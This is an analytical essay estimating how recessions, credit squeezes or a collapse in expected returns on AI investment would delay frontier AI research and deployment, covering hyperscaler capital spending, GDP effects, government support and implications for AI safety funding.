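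| Capital expenditure | Compute at end of 2028 | Compute at end of 2029 | Longest lag behind consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 3.8 | 6.2 | |
| Flat in 2027, then consensus | 3.5 | 5.8 | 3 months |
| Flat in 2027 and 2028, then consensus | 2.9 | 5.3 | 6 months |
| $495 billion a year for three years | 2.2 | 3.2 | 16 months |
| $241 billion a year for three years | 1.6 | 2.0 | 25 months |

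The companies spent $241 billion in 2024. In September 2025, analysts expected them to spend $495 billion in 2027, according to *The macro implications of the AI investment boom* (Slok, van Steenis and colleagues, 2026). A year later, that forecast had more than doubled. Even if spending fell by two-thirds and stayed there, the stock of compute would double in three years, because most existing chips would keep running and new ones would provide more compute per dollar.

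If AI progress depends entirely on compute, as it does in the long run in Whitfill and colleagues' model, a downturn delays progress by as long as it delays compute. If researchers keep improving their methods sixfold a year regardless of spending, the delay is about a quarter as long.

### An ordinary recession

Suppose output falls for a year and unemployment rises, but investors still expect AI to pay off. *AI and Financial Stability* (Slok, 2026) reports that the consensus among economists in June 2026 was a 25% chance of an American recession.

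AI customers who pay by usage could cut back within weeks. Some companies had already exhausted their yearly AI budgets by the spring, according to the New York Fed's *Minutes of the May 15, 2026, Financial Advisory Roundtable (FAR) Meeting* (2026), so AI would be an obvious place for their finance departments to look for savings. Alphabet and Meta would also lose advertising revenue. They would probably freeze hiring outside AI and postpone some chip orders, but finish the data centres already under construction.

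Keeping capital expenditure flat for one or two years would delay frontier research by between one and six months. The delay could be longer, because companies might cut spending instead of holding it flat. Google cut its capital expenditure by two-thirds in 2009, from $2.4 billion to $0.8 billion, even though its revenue grew by about 9%. It then raised capital expenditure to $4 billion in 2010. If all the hyperscalers made a cut that deep in 2027 and returned to the consensus path in 2028, their compute would fall about eight months behind, and the gap would then narrow to five or six months. However, Google had less reason to keep spending in 2009, because it was not racing anyone to build a technology that might replace its main product.

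Deployment would slow by a similar amount. Anzoategui and colleagues found that technology spread about 4% more slowly for each 1% that output was below trend. If output were 3% below trend for two years, businesses would adopt AI about three months later. Companies with idle staff might use the time to reorganise around AI, which could cancel the delay.

### A credit squeeze confined to weaker borrowers

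This case resembles the autumn of 2026, when borrowing costs rose sharply for neoclouds, developers and Oracle but not for the strongest hyperscalers. The weaker companies first postpone share sales and bond issues, then order fewer chips and leave some planned sites unbuilt, but they keep their existing data centres open.

If these companies would otherwise have supplied a fifth of new compute in 2027 and 2028, and hyperscalers replaced half of what they failed to build, total compute would be less than two months behind by the end of 2028. If nobody replaced any of it, the lag would be a little over three months. The true share is uncertain, but it would have to be far larger for such a squeeze to delay the whole frontier by a year.

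A downturn could delay a single lab much more than the frontier as a whole. If a lab had relied on weaker borrowers for half its new compute and found no other supplier, its compute would be about ten months behind by the end of 2028. OpenAI looks more exposed than Anthropic or Google DeepMind because it still spends more cash than it earns. If a rival took the affected lab's place, the frontier would hardly be delayed.

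Wide deployment should continue almost unchanged, since existing models would still run on existing chips. Prices might rise if compute remained scarce, or fall if neoclouds cut rents to raise cash.

### A collapse in expected returns

The most serious case starts with disappointing revenue. *A Slower AI Payoff Would Be Everyone's Problem* (Slok, 2026) describes how the effects could spread. Falling prices for AI services and competition from Chinese models hold down the hyperscalers' cash flow, while depreciation and committed spending continue as scheduled. Their shares fall and pull down the rest of the market. The companies then borrow more to cover the gap, and rating agencies downgrade them.

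Executives would cancel uncommitted chip orders first, because that saves the most money soonest. They would then drop options on land and power, and shut research projects far from producing revenue. Signed leases and purchase contracts would be harder to escape. The labs would keep serving paying customers, and might take much of the compute for this from experiments.

If the hyperscalers spent $495 billion a year for three years, the lag would be 16 months. If they spent only $241 billion and the labs also halved the share of compute they use for research, research compute at the end of 2029 would be no larger than at the end of 2026. The delay would then be three years under the pessimistic rule, or about ten months if methods kept improving at the old rate.

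A delay of one to two years seems most plausible, and neither extreme is very likely. Researchers could continue with untried ideas for a while, but three years is long enough for a shortage of compute to slow them down. If the shortage reduced their progress from sixfold to threefold a year, the delay would be 14 months with the milder cut and 20 months with the deeper one.

The delay could also outlast the slump. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points out that larger projects take longer to go from decision to working product, and that uncertain returns encourage investors to build in smaller steps and check the revenue before continuing. After a crash they would surely check more carefully. A hyperscaler that had given up its place in the grid connection queue would also have to wait again.

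| Case | Delay to frontier research | Delay to wide deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recession | 1 to 6 months | 0 to 3 months |
| Credit squeeze on weaker borrowers | 0 to 3 months | Close to 0 |
| Collapse in expected returns | 3 months to 3 years, most plausibly 1 to 2 years | 5 to 18 months |

The lower estimate of the deployment delay in a collapse assumes that output is 5% below trend for two years. The upper estimate assumes that AI adoption slows as much as the spread of broadband and online trading did in Britain in 2008–09. Bad publicity could add to the delay, because managers will find it harder to get a budget for AI after reports that it was a bubble. Cheap surplus computing could shorten the delay.

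### How much of American growth comes from AI?

A collapse would also weaken the economy that AI companies sell to. Torsten Slok estimates that AI accounted for 65% of recent American growth. Apollo's *AI Spending Powers 65% of GDP Growth* calculates this share by dividing the 1.3 percentage points it attributes to AI investment by total growth of about 2% over three quarters.

GDP counts only what a country produces, so statisticians subtract imports. When an American company buys a $100 server from Taiwan, investment rises by $100, imports rise by $100, and GDP does not change. Slok acknowledged that, for this reason, the true share was "likely somewhat smaller".

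The correction can be very large. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, add up the growth from software, data centres, power facilities and computers, and subtract net imports of computers and parts. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) gives their results for two quarters, in percentage points of annualised growth:

| | Last quarter of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
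|---|---|---|
| AI-related investment | 0.75 | 1.18 |
| Net imports | −0.61 | −0.45 |
| Contribution to growth | 0.14 | 0.73 |

AI supplied about a third of the economy's growth in the first quarter of 2026, when the annual growth rate was 2.1%. That share could be too high, because the categories counted as AI include ordinary software and office computers. Econbrowser's *"Core GDP" and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* found that AI-related imports roughly offset AI investment's contribution to GDP, except in the second quarter of 2026. Slok's 65% is best read as measuring how much growth in American spending depends on AI, and it substantially overstates how much growth in American production does.

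### How would an AI slump spread?

If hyperscalers cut their spending from $777 billion to $495 billion, the reduction would equal about 0.9% of American GDP. But imports would also fall, and if they absorbed the same share of the change as in the two quarters above, the direct loss to American GDP would be only 0.2% to 0.5%. Asian exporters would bear much of the rest. 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026) reports that South Korea's exports in September were more than 80% higher than a year earlier, so a slump in chip orders would hurt it badly.

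A fall in share prices could do more damage than the lost investment. The IMF's *Global economy shakes off tariff shock amid tech driven boom* (2026) puts the value of the American stock market at 226% of GDP, up from 132% in 2001. A 20% fall would therefore destroy wealth equal to 45% of GDP. If households spend 2 cents less for each dollar they lose, which is near the low end of the usual estimates, spending would fall by 0.9% of GDP. The same percentage fall in 2001 would have reduced spending by about 0.5% of GDP. Foreigners own some American shares, so the true effects would be a little smaller.

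The speed of the boom adds to the danger. Capital expenditure on data centres is on course to rise from 0.6% of American GDP in 2023 to 3.1% in 2027, according to another of Slok's analyses, reported by 鲍 in *Apollo首席经济学家：AI烧钱速度创历史之最*. That increase of 2.5 percentage points compares with 2.2 points over about a decade in the housing boom and 0.4 points in the telecoms boom. Slok warns that the reversal could be equally fast. But the housing crash was so severe partly because millions of households had borrowed against their homes and many banks held the loans, whereas far fewer households have borrowed to invest in data centres.

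Official scenarios have become more severe. The IMF estimated in October 2025 that a moderate fall in AI shares, with somewhat tighter credit, would reduce global growth by 0.4%. A year later it modelled a bust in which AI or its profits fall far short of expectations, and found that growth in 2028 could be up to 1.3 percentage points lower, though it stressed that this was not a forecast. The newer scenario assumes a worse shock, so the larger figure does not show that the world economy became more vulnerable. The Bank of England has also warned of a possible "sudden correction", especially in technology shares, as Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?* reported.

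Kurtenbach (2026) reports in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* that the IMF's main forecast already assumes the boom in AI demand will moderate. Lawder (2026) explains in *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* that global growth of 3.1% in 2026 depends on AI investment offsetting the energy shock from the war in the Middle East. If AI investment fell while oil was still expensive, the world economy would lose that support.

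### Could AI cause a recession by working too well?

Some people fear that AI will replace so many workers that too few customers can afford what companies make. In May, the New York Fed's advisers discussed a milder version, in which AI reduces labour's share of income and more money goes to richer households, which spend less of each extra dollar.

Suppose AI replaces 2 million workers who earn $80,000 a year each, and none of them finds another job. Together they lose $160 billion a year. If they would have spent 90% of that, and the people who now receive it spend 40%, total demand falls by $80 billion, or about 0.25% of American GDP. That is noticeable, but a 20% fall in the stock market would reduce demand by as much as about 7 million such job losses.

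The example also leaves out some reasons for optimism. Companies with lower costs may cut prices, leaving customers more to spend elsewhere, and many displaced workers would find new jobs. But people who merely fear for their jobs may save more. The argument is logically sound, but the employment data show little sign yet of job losses on this scale. Such a downturn would be an unusual obstacle to AI development, since companies would be buying plenty of AI at the time.

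### Rate cuts, mergers and second-hand chips

The Fed is poorly placed to help at the start of a downturn. Lichtenberg reports that almost all its officials thought in October that further rate rises would probably be appropriate. The Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System* describes a spring survey of 20 financial professionals, several of whom worried that expensive energy could force central banks to tighten policy even as growth weakened. A collapse in AI spending would remove one source of inflation, so the Fed could eventually cut rates, but that would do little for the weakest borrowers.

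Governments also have less room to respond to a downturn. The economists consulted for the World Economic Forum's *Chief Economists' Outlook* (2026) considered fiscal support the main source of resilience since 2020, but expected it to play a smaller role in future.

Bankruptcies would make computing cheaper for the survivors, because labs could buy a failed neocloud's chips at a discount. These sales would not add to the world's stock of chips, but they could move chips from companies that rented them out for routine work to labs that used them for research. Google and Microsoft could also buy half-finished data centres, which would save them much of the wait for a building and a grid connection.

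Mergers could protect the frontier in a similar way. Two labs running the same experiment learn little more than one would. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of how governments could verify limits on AI, assumes that a lab with four times the research compute advances only twice as fast. On that assumption, two equal labs that merged would advance about 1.4 times as fast as either did alone. If the slump had also halved each lab's compute, the merged lab would advance as fast as each did before the slump. In practice, it would lose some people and time in the reorganisation. Competition authorities might object to a merger between leading labs, though probably less strongly if one was about to fail.

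### Would governments pay for frontier AI?

Gulf governments are already important investors in AI. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state fund, was a founding investor in OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested in Anthropic in 2025. The New York Fed's advisers noted that such funds change how much capital is available and who can absorb the losses. A sovereign fund has no private clients who can demand their money back in a panic, so it can invest when others are selling.

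Gulf governments may need their money at home. Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026) reports that the IMF expects Saudi Arabia's economy to shrink by 3.3% in 2026 and those of Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Iraq to shrink by more than 10%, because the war has disrupted their energy exports. The Gulf states could still rescue a lab that needed $20 billion, but they are much less likely to replace several hundred billion dollars a year of lost investment while paying for their own recovery.

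The White House adviser David Sacks said in November 2025 that there would be no federal bailout for AI, after OpenAI's finance chief suggested that the government might guarantee some of the company's borrowing. He argued that if one frontier company failed, others would take its place. The New York Fed's advisers nevertheless considered whether some technology companies might come to be seen as too important to fail.

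The US government could support AI companies without calling it a bailout. It took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in 2025, and it could justify large computing contracts on grounds of national security. But existing contracts are far too small to matter. The defence department's 2025 agreements with four labs were worth up to $200 million each, less than 0.5% of the cash OpenAI expects to use in 2026. Voters have also become hostile to data centres. In November, measures restricting data centres won voter approval in 44 places, according to a count that Lichtenberg cites, so subsidising more of them would hurt lawmakers politically.

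China's state finance depends less on American investors' confidence. In January 2025 China set up a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion), and the state-owned Bank of China promised at least 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) over five years for AI and related industries. The government can tell state banks to keep lending for strategic reasons. China also entered 2026 with weak demand and very low inflation, so its central bank was freer than the Fed to keep credit cheap.

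This money could keep Chinese labs going, but it could not maintain the global pace of investment. The Bank of China has promised an average of $28 billion a year, under 4% of what the hyperscalers are spending in 2026. According to the World Economic Forum, China's economic outlook has weakened. A long property slump has also left many local governments short of revenue. American export controls limit which chips Chinese labs can buy, however much they can borrow.

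A collapse in American spending could still narrow the US lead over China. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) argues that China could benefit in the long term. That seems right if the crash is largely American and Chinese companies keep using cheap models. The benefit is less clear if the crash happens because AI has disappointed, since Chinese investors would lose confidence too and Chinese exporters would lose American customers.

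### What do forecasters of AI timelines assume?

Most forecasters assume that growth in inputs such as compute and researchers will slow, rather than modelling recessions separately. This includes the effect of tighter finance without predicting its timing. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, makes this assumption in its model. Slower growth in later years stretches out the late end of the forecast, so a technology that narrowly misses its expected date may take much longer to arrive.

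The risk of a downturn has only a small effect on an average forecast made today. If there is a 25% chance of a recession that causes a three-month delay, and a 10% chance of a collapse that causes an 18-month delay, the average delay is about two and a half months. Forecasters often revise their estimates by much more than that. In early 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project. An automated coder is AI good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

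The Effective Altruism Forum post *If an AI financial bubble popped how much would that change* gives two reasons to change a forecast after a crash. Investors' willingness to spend enormous sums is evidence that AI research is promising, and a crash would weaken that evidence. It would also leave less money for training models. A forecaster should therefore respond more strongly to a crash that followed a year of disappointing models than to one that followed an oil shock, even if spending fell by the same amount.

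Forecasters also disagree about how well AI would withstand a crash. A reader of a newsletter by Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, argued that a burst AI bubble would slow the underlying technology much more than the dot-com crash slowed the internet. Compute and algorithms have improved exponentially because investment and the number of researchers grew exponentially, and a crash would interrupt both. The point about investment is persuasive, but the earlier calculation shows that the stock of compute can keep growing after investment falls, so AI progress would slow less sharply than spending.

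AI systems that speed up research could make the delay shorter. *Agreements Have a Clock* models the period between an automated coder and AI that outperforms top experts in every scientific field. If *F* measures progress from 0 to 1 between those points, *x* is research compute and *φ(F)* is how productive the AI makes research:

*dF/dt = φ(F) × √x*

With the same compute, AI at the end of the period makes research ten times as fast as AI at the start does. Compute doubles every six months, and the progress takes about 18 months in total, with 15 for the first half and 3 for the second. Solving the equation with less compute gives the following times.

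| Research compute | First half | Second half | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every six months | 15 months | 3 months | 18 months |
| Halves at the start, then doubles every six months | 19 months | 3 months | 22 months |
| Stops growing | 24 months | 8 months | 32 months |

A lab that lost half its research compute just as it reached an automated coder would be delayed by only about four months, compared with 14 months for a complete freeze. These results depend on invented settings, especially the square root, but they suggest that a funding crash would delay AI less if it came after AI had begun to do most of the research.

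### Would a delay make AI safer?

Slower progress would give governments more time to write rules and researchers more time to learn how to control powerful systems. An essay by the AI Futures Project, reported in Axios' *First look* (2026), argues that slowing down would make several dangers easier to handle, including loss of control over AI, concentrated power and mass unemployment. The model above gives this some support, because the fastest and probably most dangerous stage would last eight months instead of three if research compute stopped growing.

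The essay calls for an international agreement under which the United States and China would verify each other's slowdown and AI companies would be far more open about their work. A crash would bring neither verification nor openness. It would remove the weakest companies first and leave the others racing with less money. Nobody would know how long the delay would last, so it would be hard to use the time well.

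Safety budgets could also shrink, because safety research brings in no immediate cash. During the technology slump of early 2023, Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team, which helped product designers apply the company's responsible AI principles. Outside funding can disappear even faster. The FTX Future Fund, a large new donor to AI safety research, collapsed in November 2022 along with the cryptocurrency exchange that funded it.

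Whether a delay leaves more safety research done before a dangerous milestone depends on how deeply labs and donors cut. If the milestone was *T* years away, the downturn delays it by *d* years, and safety work falls by a share *c* for the whole period, the total amount increases only if:

*c < d / (T + d)*

If a downturn delayed a milestone from two years away to three, cutting the annual safety research budget by more than a third would mean less safety research was done before the milestone than without the downturn. If an ordinary recession delayed it by only three months, a cut of more than 11% would have the same effect. A mild recession could therefore be worse for safety than a long slump. This calculation covers only the quantity of research. Some benefits of extra time, such as watching how existing models behave, don't depend on the budget.

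The recovery could also be dangerous, because companies could reach new capabilities faster than safety researchers and regulators had planned for. If capital expenditure stayed at $495 billion for three years and then returned to $1.15 trillion in 2030, the stock of compute would double in that year, whereas it would grow by only about half on the consensus path. Researchers would also have a backlog of ideas to try on the new machines, as OpenAI apparently did when its pretraining improved so quickly in 2026. Companies would still be behind where they would have been without the slump, but they could make the last stage of progress towards transformative AI more quickly.

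The effects of a crash would also depend on its cause. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* considers a bust in which language models turn out not to lead to general AI. Its description of slow progress no longer fits the record of 2026, but if such a bust did happen, some of today's safety research might not apply to whatever replaced those models. The IMF also noted that an out-of-control AI system or a devastating cyberattack using AI could destroy investors' confidence. Governments would be much more likely to use the delay to regulate after a crash like that than after an ordinary failure to make money, which might well lead politicians to conclude that AI no longer needed their attention. Companies would also find it harder to defend cuts to safety if an AI disaster had caused the crash.
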